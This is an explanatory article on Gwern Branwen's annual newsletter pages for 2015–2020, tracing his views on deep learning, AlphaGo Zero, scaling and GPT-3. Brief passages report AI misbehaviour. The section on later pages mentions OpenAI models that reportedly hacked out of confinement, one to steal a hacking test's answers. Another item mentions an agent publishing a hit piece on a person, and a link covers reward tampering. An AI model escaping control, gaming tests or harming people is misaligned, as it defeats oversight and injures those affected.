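# Gwern Branwen's annual "News" pages, 2015–2020

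## What the annual pages are and how they are put together

Gwern Branwen is the pseudonym of an independent essayist who writes about statistics, genetics, artificial intelligence (AI) and other subjects on his website, Gwern.net. He also runs a newsletter, which has a summary page for each year from 2015 to 2020, titled *2015 News*, *2016 News* and so on. The site files each summary as issue 13, after the year's twelve monthly issues. These pages list his own writings and the links he thought best. Most also include an overview, an essay in which he judges the year field by field. AI usually comes first in the overviews and takes up the most room, so the series records how one close, opinionated observer saw AI in the years before large language models reached the general public.

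### From monthly lists to a yearly selection

Gwern adds to his essays bit by bit over years, so readers have trouble noticing what is new. In his *Changelog*, he gives this as his reason for sending a monthly newsletter that describes the more interesting changes, along with links and reviews. He had tried an automatic feed of every edit but dropped it because it was "nothing but noise for readers", as he explains in *Towards Better RSS Feeds*. There he proposes a "temporal hierarchy" that runs from raw edits up to summaries, and the annual page fits at the top of it.

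The May 2021 issue of the e-mail edition, *Gwern.net Newsletter*, is typical of the monthly issues. It opens with a short list of Gwern's own writings, followed by dozens of links under fixed headings such as AI, genetics, and statistics and meta-science. Each entry has a title, usually authors and a year, and often a remark in parentheses, such as a key number or a verdict. Gwern selected from twelve such lists for the annual page. As early as 2015, he complained that there were so many results in AI and genetics that it was "difficult to pick just 10".

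### His own writings, and the essay on tool AI

The lists of his own work help explain how Gwern formed his opinions, since he had often run the kind of model he was judging. *2016 News* lists an essay on the statistical power of twin studies that revisits an old Scottish milk experiment. *2018 News* lists Danbooru2017, a dataset of 2.94 million anime images with 77.5 million descriptive tags; Style2Paints, a program that colors line drawings, was trained on it. *2019 News* lists an essay on retraining GPT-2, OpenAI's language model, to write English poetry. The 2020 list opens with "GPT-3 implications & the scaling hypothesis" and also includes a failed attempt to improve GPT-2's music by training on preferences, which he labels a "Null Result".

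Nearly all of this work uses deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. Each layer consists of simple units that pass numbers to the next layer. Training repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts the connections between units to reduce the error. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and receives rewards that depend on the results. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. One generates samples, such as pictures of faces, and the other tries to distinguish them from real data. Scaling means improving a model by using a larger network, more data and more computing power, with little change in method.

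*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, one of the 2016 writings, deals directly with danger from AI. It answers a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. A tool, in Karnofsky's sense, works out which action would best serve some aim and reports it to a person, while an agent also carries it out. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, shows the best one and leaves the driving to the user. He thought a very capable AI could stay a tool and would then be extremely useful and far safer, since it would have no drive of its own and so no reason to trick anyone.

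Gwern thinks competition would push people away from tools, for two reasons. The economic reason is that the human becomes the bottleneck. If a person accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading system, no improvement to the software can make the whole system more than twice as fast, and a rival who removes the person will win. People also contribute less as the software improves. In "advanced chess", humans play with computer help. From about 2007, victories there came increasingly from human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

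His other reason is that being able to act can make a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to collect, which part of an input to examine and how long to compute will learn more from the same resources than one that can't. Statisticians see this effect in adaptive trials, which shift effort toward the comparisons still in doubt and can often stop early. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can do at least as well as a tool, because it can always decline to act, and can do better when acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless and looks far enough ahead for its exploration to be worthwhile.

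The economic argument looks stronger than the argument from intelligence. By 2026, Gwern's monthly pages linked to reports of AI systems acting unsupervised, including "An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me" in *February 2026 News*. The argument from intelligence depends on a very broad sense of "action". A network that gives more weight to one corner of a photograph is making a choice, but it does so inside a calculation, and a person can still decide whether to act on its answer. Gwern replies that there is no hard boundary between an algorithm and its environment, only layers, and that a system that controls more of them can do more.

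Later language models complicate the claim that agency makes a system intelligent, because they got most of their ability from predicting fixed text, without acting on anything. Gwern does grant in the essay that reinforcement learning is "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". In a passage he must have added after 2016, he remarks that GPT-3 learned to imitate agents from prediction alone. This counts against Karnofsky's idea of a safe tool, but it also somewhat weakens the claim about agency.

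Little of this worry appears in the overviews, and someone who read only them would take Gwern for an AI enthusiast with few fears. In a parenthetical aside in *2017 News*, he asks how the present would look any different if deep learning did lead to a Singularity, the runaway growth of machine intelligence. In the 2019 overview he predicts that a general AI will "recursively self-improve" but does not discuss whether that would be safe. The only clear reference to safety on that page is a link to a paper by Everitt and Hutter on reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the signal meant to train it. He expresses alarm most plainly about genetics. In 2017 he wrote that genome synthesis, the building of whole genomes from scratch, "continues to greatly concern me".

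### Traffic, overview, links and books

After the writings, the pages for 2016 to 2019 give traffic figures for the site. *2017 News* reports that traffic was up, but it counts only July 2017 to January 2018. The full-year figure, which Gwern published a year later, is 13 percent below 2016's. Traffic rose 85 percent in 2019, mainly because of This Waifu Does Not Exist, his site of GAN-generated anime faces. He warns that some archived pages he hosted for defunct or altered websites also inflated the total.

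| Annual page | Subjects of the overview | Pageviews in the year | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| *2015 News* | genetics and AI, in one paragraph | no figure | no figure |
| *2016 News* | AI, genetics, virtual reality | 635,123 | 312,659 |
| *2017 News* | AI, genetics, virtual reality, Bitcoin, politics | 551,635 (from *2018 News*) | 265,836 |
| *2018 News* | the same five | 736,486 | 332,993 |
| *2019 News* | AI, genetics, virtual reality, Bitcoin and darknet markets | 1,361,195 | 671,774 |
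| *2020 News* | heading only | no figure | no figure |

The passages outside AI and genetics are shorter. The one on virtual reality is the most instructive because it shows Gwern lowering his expectations as the evidence came in. In 2016 he reviewed the disasters skeptics had predicted for the new headsets, found that none had happened, and concluded that "VR is here to stay". A year later he wondered about a breakout moment. By 2019 the Oculus Quest, a wireless headset close to what he had hoped for, was selling out, yet he wrote "There is no VR wave" and expected adoption to take decades, as it had for personal computers. On Bitcoin, he treated the 2017 bubble as a repeat of earlier ones, admitted that he had profited, and argued that the currency's lasting effect would be the cryptographic research it prompted. By 2019 he found "little of note" there and wrote about the closing of darknet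 markets instead. The politics passages appear only in 2017 and 2018, the first half of Donald Trump's term, and complain that his presidency received far more attention than it deserved.

The links come next, grouped by topic, with genetics first, then AI, statistics, psychology, biology, politics, technology, economics, philosophy and fiction. The "best links of the year" are the best that Gwern shared that year, whenever they were published. Most of the AI entries are new papers, but on the 2016 page he also recommends a 1987 article on why social programs fail their evaluations. He gave up on covering reinforcement learning, explaining on the 2017 and 2018 pages that papers were appearing too fast to single out more than a few, and referred readers to a Reddit forum. The lists are therefore a good guide to what interested him but a poor measure of how much happened in a field. The page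 ends with books, films and anime. The 2018 lists include *Bad Blood*, John Carreyrou's account of the Theranos fraud, and eight seasons of *My Little Pony*.

Saved text copies of these pages lose some list entries. One copy of the 2016 page shows four items under Gwern's writings and omits the tool-AI essay. It also omits WaveNet, a network that generates speech, from the AI links. Readers can check for missing entries in the site's "link bibliographies", which *September 2021 News* announced as a new feature. The bibliography for the 2016 page has 236 links, including both missing items.

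### The empty 2020 overview and the later pages

Gwern wrote a single paragraph above the links for the 2015 page, and long overviews for the 2016 to 2019 pages. *2020 News* lists nine writings, but there is nothing under its "Overview" heading, no titles are listed under its headings for books and films, and it has no links section.

The gap in the 2020 page is almost certainly real. Faulty copying might explain a missing list, but the copies that drop list entries still keep the prose of the 2016–2019 overviews. The site's *‘newsletter/2020’ directory* dates all thirteen issues of 2020, including the annual page, to 2019, which suggests that Gwern set up blank pages for the year in advance. He seems to have filled in only the writings on the annual page, whose subtitle still mentions "some general discussion of the year".

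Annual pages also exist for later years. *January 2022 News* points back to one for 2021, and the *‘newsletter/2022’ directory*, *‘newsletter/2023’ directory* and *‘newsletter/2024’ directory* each list one as issue 13. A listed page may not contain an essay, however. *2024 News* is an unfilled template, with "TODO" where the writings should be and nothing under any topic heading.

The e-mail edition ended with the May 2021 issue, which Gwern sent out on June 11 of that year. Its Substack feed had nothing newer as of May 2026. The monthly pages continue on the website. *July 2026 News* still has the label "links on TODO" and several empty headings. Its AI section opens with AI risk, a topic nearly absent from the old overviews, in an item about two internal OpenAI models that hacked their way out of confinement, one of them to steal the answers to a hacking test.

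### How far the pages can serve as dated evidence

Gwern finished the annual pages after each year ended. The 2015 paragraph refers to "January 2016's news", and the traffic count in *2017 News* runs through January 2018. In *2018 News* he recalls being disappointed by how little progress DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had shown on the video game StarCraft II, and adds that "it turned out I just needed more patience". DeepMind unveiled its StarCraft program in January 2019, so he may have written the remark that month or inserted it later.

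He also kept editing the pages after publishing them. *About This Website* describes the site's ideal as stable, long-term essays "which improve over time", and he applies this to the newsletters to some extent. The 2016 page cites three papers dated 2019 or 2020. One of them, Steven Levitt's study of people who let a coin toss settle a major decision, had circulated as a working paper in 2016, so Gwern probably just updated the reference. Another, by Richmond-Rakerd and colleagues, follows a related 2016 paper in the same entry and seems to have been added later.

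Scripts on the site also label past years with how long ago they were and adjust old prices for inflation, so the $1,000 genome of 2016 now also appears as $1,384.61. In the 2017 overview, a script treated the "2000" in a remark about 2,000 years of studying Go as the year 2000 and labeled it as 26 years ago.

None of this suggests that Gwern tidied up his record, since his mistakes are still there. For example, he wrote in the 2016 overview that the version of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that won 60 online games in a row had "presumably" learned purely by playing itself. DeepMind later explained that the program had started from human games, but the guess is still on the page. His forecasts and hopes therefore probably read much as they did when he posted them. His statements about how something turned out, and any single citation, call for more caution because they may have been added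 years after the rest of the page.

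## AI in the 2015–2018 pages: from a surge of results to a theory of what machines find easy

Gwern's first annual assessment of AI, in *2015 News*, takes up part of one paragraph. He calls the pace of progress "dizzying" and singles out the residual network, from Microsoft's research laboratory, because other people's year-end roundups had missed it. Until then, adding many more layers to a neural network often made it worse, even on its own training data. A residual network adds the input of each small group of layers to that group's output. The layers then only have to learn what to change, and a group that isn't needed can pass its input through almost unchanged. This let researchers train networks with hundreds of layers.

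His only complaint about AI that year was that it overshadowed news from other fields, such as an experiment in which worms kept a long-term memory through freezing and revival. He forecast that 2015 "will not be exceptional but marks a new normal" for AI and genetics. He had already seen the news of January 2016, the month DeepMind revealed AlphaGo, which made the forecast safer. A year later he opened his overview by calling 2016 another "banner year".

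### 2016: AlphaGo, translation and two forecasts

In October 2015 AlphaGo played Go at the level of a weak professional. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. A refined version then won 60 fast online games in a row, many of them against top professionals. In *2016 News* Gwern took the speed of this rise as a sign of "the potential for rapid advance". He was also impressed by Google Translate, which had switched to neural networks and, in his view, made the largest jump in translation quality in decades. Even translations between Japanese and English, previously gibberish, had become "semi-comprehensible".

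Yet he called research on architecture, meaning how the parts of a network fit together, the "most exciting work". He liked external memories that a network could read and write, "synthetic gradients" that let parts of a large network train without waiting for one another, and networks that learned to design other networks. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), he recalls having been "very interested" in automated design but concludes that it was "just a waste of compute" compared with enlarging a standard model.

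GANs were the disappointment of 2016 for Branwen. They could draw larger pictures than before, including convincing birds and flowers, but they had not improved any practical task. He called them "a solution in search of a problem" and hoped that in 2017 someone would use them for planning "or something".

He also expected planning to return. For three years, most of the leading reinforcement learning systems had been model-free, meaning they had no internal model of what an action would lead to. A planning system has a model of its surroundings and can use it to test a series of actions before taking any. Gwern thought there would "doubtless" be more planning in 2017.

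His other forecast was for large networks that handle many tasks at once. He argued that artificial networks do not decay like neurons and that no skull or food supply limits their size. Tasks also overlap, so learning one helps a network learn the next from fewer examples. He saw the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most networks, as the main obstacle and expected more such networks as that memory grew.

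In *2017 News*, Branwen writes that model-based methods had re-emerged "as I hoped in 2016", and he lists ten papers under the mocking label "deep learning can't do planning". Two of them date from 2016, so the revival had started before the year he had predicted.

GANs improved more than he had expected, and he ranked them second among the advances of 2017. The Wasserstein GAN changed the training objective, which made GANs much less prone to collapse. CycleGAN learned to turn horses into zebras from two unmatched sets of photographs, which he felt "should not work". Nvidia's ProGAN produced faces about a thousand pixels wide that he could tell from real ones only by looking closely at the eyes. Robotics researchers had begun using GANs to train machines by imitation. Still, he thought GANs were "a while off" from being critical to anything, and this proved more accurate than his belief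 that they would be important for learning without labels. By 2022 he wrote that diffusion models, which make a picture by gradually removing noise, had come "out of nowhere" and taken over image generation.

### AlphaGo Zero and expert iteration

Gwern's "single biggest breakthrough of the year" for 2017 was DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. It started with random moves, learned only by playing itself, without any human games, and became stronger than the AlphaGo that beat Lee. Self-play had worked for backgammon in the early 1990s, in a program called TD-Gammon, but attempts to extend it to other games had failed because training was unstable. A network that practices only against its latest self can learn to exploit that opponent's quirks and forget how to handle anything else.

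AlphaGo Zero avoids this with a method called expert iteration, which Anthony and colleagues invented independently that year. It runs in a cycle:

1. The network looks at a position and produces a probability for each legal move, along with an estimate of who will win.
2. A tree search uses these guesses to decide which lines of play to explore. It looks ahead through many possible continuations and spends most of its effort on the moves that keep looking good.
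3. The program picks a move according to how much effort the search spent on each one, and continues in this way to the end of the game.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's preferences and its estimate of the winner comes closer to the actual result.
5. The improved network goes back to the first step, where its better guesses make the search stronger too.

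Suppose the network gives an attacking move 60 percent and a quiet move 10 percent. The search looks ahead, finds that the attack fails several moves later, and spends 70 percent of its effort on the quiet move. Training pushes the network's 10 percent toward 70, so that next time it favors the quiet move at a glance. Apart from a small term that discourages extreme settings, the quantity that training reduces is

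(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Here v is the network's estimate of the result and z is the actual result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss). For each move a, p(a) is the probability the network assigns to it and π(a) is the share of the search effort devoted to it.

The network therefore always learns from play somewhat better than its own, which probably explains much of the stability. Gwern was less sure. In *October 2017 News* he credits the improved estimates from the search but adds "somehow?" when explaining why the network stops forgetting. His summary also gets DeepMind's method slightly wrong. He writes that the network learns to estimate who is winning from the search, but it learns this from the game's final result and learns its move probabilities from the search.

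He thought the paper might prove "in the long run more important than the original AlphaGo paper". Two months later, in *December 2017 News*, he reported that the same method had matched or beaten Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, and that it generalized "even better than I expected". In the annual page he recommends it for any problem in which actions change a situation and bring rewards, but he leaves out a limitation he had mentioned in October. The search has to be able to try out moves, which is easy in a board game with exact rules but much harder in a kitchen.

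The basic pattern carries over to other fields. In 2022 Gwern suggested that a language model could write hard questions for itself, answer each one many times, and train on the majority answers. The majority vote replaces the tree search as the slow procedure whose results the network learns to produce quickly.

### Missing giants and a missing paper

The large networks he had forecast a year earlier did not arrive on schedule. "One thing missing from 2017 for me was use of very large NNs", he wrote, without mentioning his forecast. He blamed hardware, since researchers outside Google were reaching the limit of what they could test in a reasonable time on their GPUs. In December he had noted that a group of 64 of Google's second-generation chips would deliver 11,500 teraflops (trillions of calculations a second), nearly 900 times the roughly 13 of a good consumer GPU. He hoped that Google's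 chips and new startups would break Nvidia's "costly monopoly", but in 2022 he was still writing about a GPU shortage.

Hardware is a reasonable explanation, but it doesn't account for what he overlooked. His 2017 links include "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the Transformer, the network design behind BERT and the GPT models. He describes it only as the best available machine translation, and the overview does not mention it.

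He missed another paper altogether, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), which a team at the Chinese company Baidu posted on December 1, 2017. It was the strongest evidence yet that scaling up would improve results. The team measured how a network's errors fall as its training data grow, in translation, language modeling, image recognition and speech recognition. Over a wide range, the error followed a power law, roughly a × m^(−b), where m is the amount of data and a and b are constants that depend on the task. This means that every doubling of the data cuts the error by the same fraction, about 7 percent if b is 0.1. A laboratory could therefore use small experiments to estimate what a large one would achieve.

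Gwern did not link the paper in his December 2017 or January 2018 issues. He chose the annual links from the monthly lists, so its absence from *2017 News* is probably not a copying error. Others noticed it quickly. In March 2018 Adrian Colyer, who reviewed computer science papers on his blog, called it "a really wonderful study with far-reaching implications" in *Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically* (2018).

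In his *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, recorded in August 2024, Gwern said that the Baidu paper "should have been the most important paper of the year", but that people had been too busy discussing Transformers or AlphaZero, the chess-playing successor to AlphaGo Zero, to notice it. This fairly describes his own newsletter, whose AI links for December 2017 begin with AlphaZero. He eventually added the paper to *Machine Learning Scaling*, his bibliography on the subject.

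### 2018: language models and OpenAI Five

Gwern puts language first in *2018 News*, writing that "the DL revolution came for NLP" (natural-language processing). The example he links is Google's BERT, a Transformer that learned by filling in words removed from ordinary text. Researchers could then adapt it to a task such as answering questions with a modest number of labeled examples.

OpenAI's first GPT model had used a similar method several months earlier, learning to predict the next word in a large body of text and then receiving further training for each task. According to a copy of the announcement on Longterm Wiki, dated June 11, 2018, the model beat specialized designs on 9 of 12 language tests. Gwern left it out of *June 2018 News*, *December 2018 News* and the annual page. This omission is easier to excuse than the Baidu one, because BERT soon outperformed GPT-1 and received most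 of the attention.

His later memory is open to doubt, though. In the 2024 interview he recalls GPT-1 coming out and being amazed by its "unsupervised sentiment neuron". OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* describes that discovery in an earlier system, and dates from April 2017, more than a year before GPT-1. OpenAI had trained a network only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found that one of its units tracked whether a review was positive or negative. He may well have been impressed at the time, but he has merged two events. Neither GPT-1 nor the sentiment neuron appears in the annual pages for those years.

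The 2018 result he praises most warmly is OpenAI Five, a team of five AI players for the video game Dota 2. Two teams of five fight over a map, and each side sees only part of what the other is doing. Players need quick reactions, and because a match lasts most of an hour, they also need a long-term strategy. Many researchers expected such a game to require special methods for long-term planning. In June Gwern noted with pleasure that OpenAI had reached human amateur level with a standard learning algorithm, a standard network with memory, and 19 days of self-play on a great many computers. "Deep learning scales", he wrote. He found it "more concerning" that the system could reach human level despite bugs in its code that made it crash.

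His phrase "human-level" in the overview needs some qualification, since his own links show that OpenAI Five lost both of its matches against professionals that August. It did not beat the reigning world champions until April 2019. He had been right about the method, and his comment from June is the closest he came in these four years to the argument he would soon make about scale.

### Moravec's paradox and the one-second rule

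In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make computers match an adult at checkers or on an intelligence test than to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Gwern argues in the 2018 overview that "the rise of DL [deep learning] has been the fall of Moravec's paradox".

He begins by suggesting that people in 2008 would have shrugged if told that a computer would play Go at a human level by 2030, and that they are far more surprised by self-driving cars in cities or by artificial faces and voices that seem real. These reactions show what people expected, which is not quite the same as what is difficult for machines. Producing a picture of a face is also a different skill from moving a hand.

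His better argument is that neural networks link perception to reasoning. Older AI programs reasoned with symbols such as CAT, but nobody could write a program that reliably got from a photograph of a cat to the symbol, so they couldn't reason about what a photograph showed. Neural networks supply the missing step by turning a picture into a list of numbers that captures much of what it shows. Gwern therefore saw a "pincer movement" in which neural networks had taken over quick, intuitive judgments, while older methods such as tree search already outperformed people in some fields that call for long thought. AlphaGo combined neural networks with tree search.

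He marks the boundary with a rule that he credits, with an "I think", to the AI researcher Yann LeCun: deep learning can now do anything that a person can do with less than a second of thought. He expected the limit to rise gradually as networks grew and methods improved. The rule probably comes from another researcher, Andrew Ng, whose more cautious 2016 version covered only mental tasks and said that AI could "probably" automate them, now or in the near future. Gwern's version was too strong for 2018. Driving is mostly split-second judgments, yet on the same page he calls driverless cars the year's biggest disappointment in AI.

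By late 2026, AI was no longer limited to mental tasks that take a person about a second. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving five of the six problems. Contestants get nine hours for all six. Gwern was right about the direction of progress, but larger networks were only part of the reason for it. Models also learned to write out their intermediate steps, which breaks a long problem into many short ones. In 2022 he was already describing the gains from this "inner-monologue" technique as "really striking".

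Movement has been harder to automate. Language models reached gold-medal scores in mathematics before any company sold a robot that could reliably clear the table in an unfamiliar kitchen. That order looks a lot like what Moravec described.

### Driverless cars

In his 2017 overview, Gwern counted the start of Google's driverless service in Phoenix among the year's ambitious commercial moves. He expected 2018 to be "the year of self-driving cars" because Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, had promised a full public launch. Waymo repeatedly delayed the launch, and when it came in December, Gwern called it a "paper launch" because he could see no difference from the small trials Waymo was already running.

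In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Gwern argued that this should not have changed anyone's view of the technology, because Uber had disabled the car's emergency braking, given the safety driver no alerts and halved the number of safety drivers. Relying on a preliminary report by federal investigators, he wrote that the software detected the woman well in advance and would have braked if Uber had not disabled that function. The final report, in 2019, was more critical of the software, which had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognized her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. His wider point still holds, since a bad system is little evidence about the best one. He also asked what had gone wrong at Waymo, which was a more useful question.

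He was still pessimistic in 2022, when he predicted "no major progress in self-driving cars" over the next two years, even if robots in general did well. He argued that cars could not carry computers powerful enough for the largest models and had to be extremely reliable. The existing companies were also cautious and tied to old equipment, so he thought a "brash" startup might succeed instead.

This forecast failed, and Waymo, the cautious incumbent, pulled ahead. It announced 100,000 paid rides a week in August 2024, just after the two years were up, and the figure was 250,000 by April 2025. Waymo's own safety studies have found that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. Gwern has since added notes to many of the essay's other predictions, including one that he calls his most important mistake, but he has not marked this one as wrong.

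His concern about reliability is still partly justified. In May 2025 Waymo issued a software recall for about 1,200 cars because some had run into gates, chains and similar barriers at low speed. It began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, five years after opening its driverless service in Phoenix to everyone. The need for reliability slowed Waymo down but did not stop it from building a large service.

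### Blue-collar jobs

Gwern was also cautious about predicting that robots would replace workers. Even if the software problem were solved, he wrote in 2018, robot bodies would remain expensive, and a minimum-wage human "has a lot of advantages". He expected plenty of blue-collar jobs "for a long time to come", but thought they would be "increasingly crummy". He linked this to the historian Peter Turchin's idea of elite overproduction, in which a society educates more people for high positions than it can place in them, and the disappointed graduates become a source of political conflict.

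So far Gwern has been right that manual jobs would last. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) estimated which tasks in each American occupation a language model could help people do in half the time. Better-paid jobs generally had more such tasks, while dishwashers and cement masons had none. The paper estimated what the software could do, not how many jobs were lost, and it left out robots. But the results fit Gwern's expectation about manual work, and they fit poorly with his claim that Moravec's paradox no longer held.

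The prediction that the jobs would get worse is harder to judge, because estimates of this kind don't show how pay or conditions in manual work have changed since 2018. Gwern said little about the danger to office work. He thought graduates would be unhappy because there were too few good positions, not because software would do their jobs.

He did expect factories to be "salivating" over better robots. Carmakers including BMW and Mercedes-Benz have since tested humanoid robots in their plants. If these robots become cheap and dependable, his main reason for expecting factory jobs to last will no longer apply.

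## The 2019 and 2020 pages: the case for scale

"The theme of 2019 was scaling", Gwern wrote in *2019 News*, citing very different systems as evidence. GPT-2, OpenAI's language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), wrote coherent paragraphs after learning only to predict the next word. Nvidia's StyleGAN generated convincing faces. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached grandmaster level at StarCraft II. DeepMind's MuZero mastered Go, chess and Atari games without being given the rules. It learned to predict what each move would lead to and used those predictions to search ahead, whereas AlphaGo Zero needed an exact simulator of the game to do so.

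Critics had long predicted that size alone would stop paying and that researchers would need more elegant methods. Gwern thought these results came from well beyond the point where the critics had expected failure. He concluded that "the strong connectionist thesis" looked more correct every year. Connectionism is the view that intelligence arises from many simple units that learn, with no hand-built symbolic rules. He packs his strong version into one very long sentence, which makes six claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system about as broadly capable as a person:

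1. It needs a very large number of units, but each can be fairly simple.
2. Training should adjust the whole network together, for a long time, on a wide variety of tasks that mix text, images and other data.
3. Under that pressure the network will develop its own ways of learning, including internal stand-ins for the reward. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn.
4. Those learned methods will let it generalize, reason, and pick up a new task from a few examples or none.
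5. The final reward is the only guidance it needs.
6. Nobody has to build special modules for symbolic reasoning, do extensive hand-engineering or invent a new kind of computer.

The year's results support the first two claims much better than the last two. MuZero still relied on a human-written tree search, AlphaStar began by imitating human games, and GPT-2 learned without any reward.

Gwern also pointed to the year's most discussed editorial on deep learning, Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which helps at first, but progress then stalls and a more general method that uses far more computation overtakes it. Sutton's claim is narrower than Gwern's. He says that search and learning both keep improving with computation, but not that a large enough network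 can do without search. MuZero, which uses both, fits his lesson better than it fits the strong connectionist thesis.

### Why deep learning came as a surprise

In the 2019 page's subtitle, Gwern promises "an intellectual autobiography of the past decade". A draft from it survives as *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, in which he asks why he and nearly everyone else had ignored connectionism when a few people, including Hans Moravec, had roughly foreseen its rise. He also asks whether those who ignored it were "wrong, or just unlucky".

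His answer is an "epistemic trap". When computers are weak and data scarce, a researcher can always get better results by building in what people already know. A general method that has to learn everything from data does worst then. Funders see the poor results and give it little money, so nobody can afford the many failed trials needed to find the right techniques. Hardware keeps getting cheaper, but by then few people take the projections seriously. Eventually a gaming graphics card is enough to produce a result that nobody can dispute. This happened in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network that a graduate student trained on two such cards.

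The curves he describes do sometimes cross, so a comparison made early in training can mislead. *January 2020 News* (2020) links to work on robots that find their way through buildings. After 5 million steps of practice, the learned systems did worse than classical mapping and planning. After 75 million steps they did better, and a later system was still improving as it approached a billion steps.

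But the trap is too easy to use as an excuse. Supporters of any failing method can say that it needs a bigger computer, and the draft gives no way that someone in 1995 could have told which of them were right. Gwern seems aware of this, since he asks "what graph should I have believed" and can't name one. That is a fair defense for the 1990s, but a much weaker one after December 2017, when Baidu published such a graph.

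He also claims that no alternate history could have brought deep learning decades earlier. Yet a few months later, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, he wrote that GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, "could have been done decades ago" with the world's computing resources. The arithmetic supports his earlier claim. He puts GPT-3's training at 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or 3,640 days on a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations a second. The first supercomputer that fast appeared in 2008 and would have needed about ten years to train GPT-3.

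The two essays also differ on blame. If the trap was real, the skeptics of the 1990s judged reasonably from what they could see. But in the later essay, Gwern wishes "shame and humiliation" on the critics and says that AI researchers have no coherent model of how progress happens. The blogger Scott Alexander is kinder to the researchers. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, he credits the 352 experts who answered a 2016 survey by Katja Grace with having foreseen the AI revolution. Both could be right, because people can accurately predict when something will happen without understanding what will cause it.

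### GPT-3

*2020 News* has no overview, so Gwern's verdict on the year has to be taken from *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the first essay in its list of writings. The essay grew out of a discussion in *May 2020 News* (2020). Gwern was already looking ahead to GPT-3 in January, when he wrote "onwards to GPT-3?" next to an OpenAI paper showing that language models improved predictably with size.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes GPT-3, a network with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. Brown and colleagues put each task into the text GPT-3 had to continue, without training it further. For translation, a user could type some English sentences with their French versions and then one more English sentence. In the "few-shot" setting the text usually included 10 to 100 examples, in the "one-shot" setting it included one, and in the "zero-shot"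 setting it included an instruction but no examples.

GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples and 85 with several. On TriviaQA, examples raised its accuracy from 64.3 percent to 71.2 percent, which equaled or beat the best systems specially trained to answer from memory. OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters. As the models got larger, average scores across 42 tests rose faster with a few examples than with none, so the larger models made better use of the examples. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes that this ability was mostly absent in GPT-2.

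GPT-3 remained weak at judging whether one statement follows from another and on some reading comprehension tests. Brown and colleagues also warn against treating the 42-test average as a rigorous measure. But the chart of few-shot results convinced Branwen. In the 2024 interview he calls GPT-3 "the crucial test" of scaling and says he wrote the essay out of anger at people on Twitter who dismissed the results.

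Branwen's first main conclusion was that the gains from larger models were holding up. He had expected a model closer to 100 billion parameters and had suspected, from other recent models, that the gains were already shrinking. His second was that meta-learning had appeared without anyone designing the network for it, as the third claim of his 2019 thesis requires.

GPT-3 also changed his thesis. In 2019 he had expected general intelligence to grow "purely from the ultimate reward signals". GPT-3 had learned from text with no reward, and he now saw prediction as the foundation. He borrowed an image from Yann LeCun in which learning from raw data is the cake and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. In *December 2020 News*, he advised researchers who wanted to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning to instead build datasets that force a network to learn such reasoning, for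 instance by collecting millions of Amazon listings with their shipping weights.

### From predicting text to understanding it

Gwern bases his argument that prediction could lead to intelligence on how many bits of information a model needs, on average, to identify the next character. Fewer bits mean better prediction. His figures are only illustrative. An untrained model needs 8 bits. Learning which letters are common brings this down to about 5, and learning spelling and punctuation to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense.

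After that, each improvement is smaller and harder to achieve. A model that always matches "Janelle" with "she" improves by less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses the pronoun at random. People score about 0.7 bits per character. The gap between the model and people comes from everything the model still gets wrong, such as whether ice cream melts in a freezer or whether a character who died ten sentences ago is still dead. Gwern argues that a model would have to understand what it reads to close that gap.

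Branwen admits that he had never found the argument that learning to predict text could produce intelligence convincing, and that it felt "too much like a magic trick". Even if a perfect predictor would have to be intelligent, training might never produce one. Training might need more text than exists, or the network might keep memorizing facts without learning to reason. GPT-3 persuaded him because its abilities had broadened as its predictions improved.

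He then estimated how far this could go. OpenAI had found that GPT-3's prediction error followed

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where C is the computing power used in training, in petaflop/s-days. For GPT-3 this gives 1.73, and for a model with a thousand times the computing power, 1.24. Gwern writes that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's error, but he seems to have mixed units, using a base-2 logarithm for GPT-2 and a formula based on natural logarithms for GPT-3. In matching units the drop is about a quarter. This helps his case, because the next thousandfold increase would then lower the error by slightly more than the step that produced few-shot learning.

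In a footnote, Branwen guesses that GPT-3's error was twice a human's and calculates that matching people would take 2.2 million times its computing power. Training runs would reach that size in 2027 if the largest kept doubling every 3.4 months, or in 2038 if everyone waited for the price to fall to $1 billion. He calls the extrapolation irresponsible and doubts that the doubling could last. The largest runs of 2025 used very roughly a thousand times GPT-3's computing power, yet models were already outperforming most people on many difficult tests, so something besides larger training runs must have helped.

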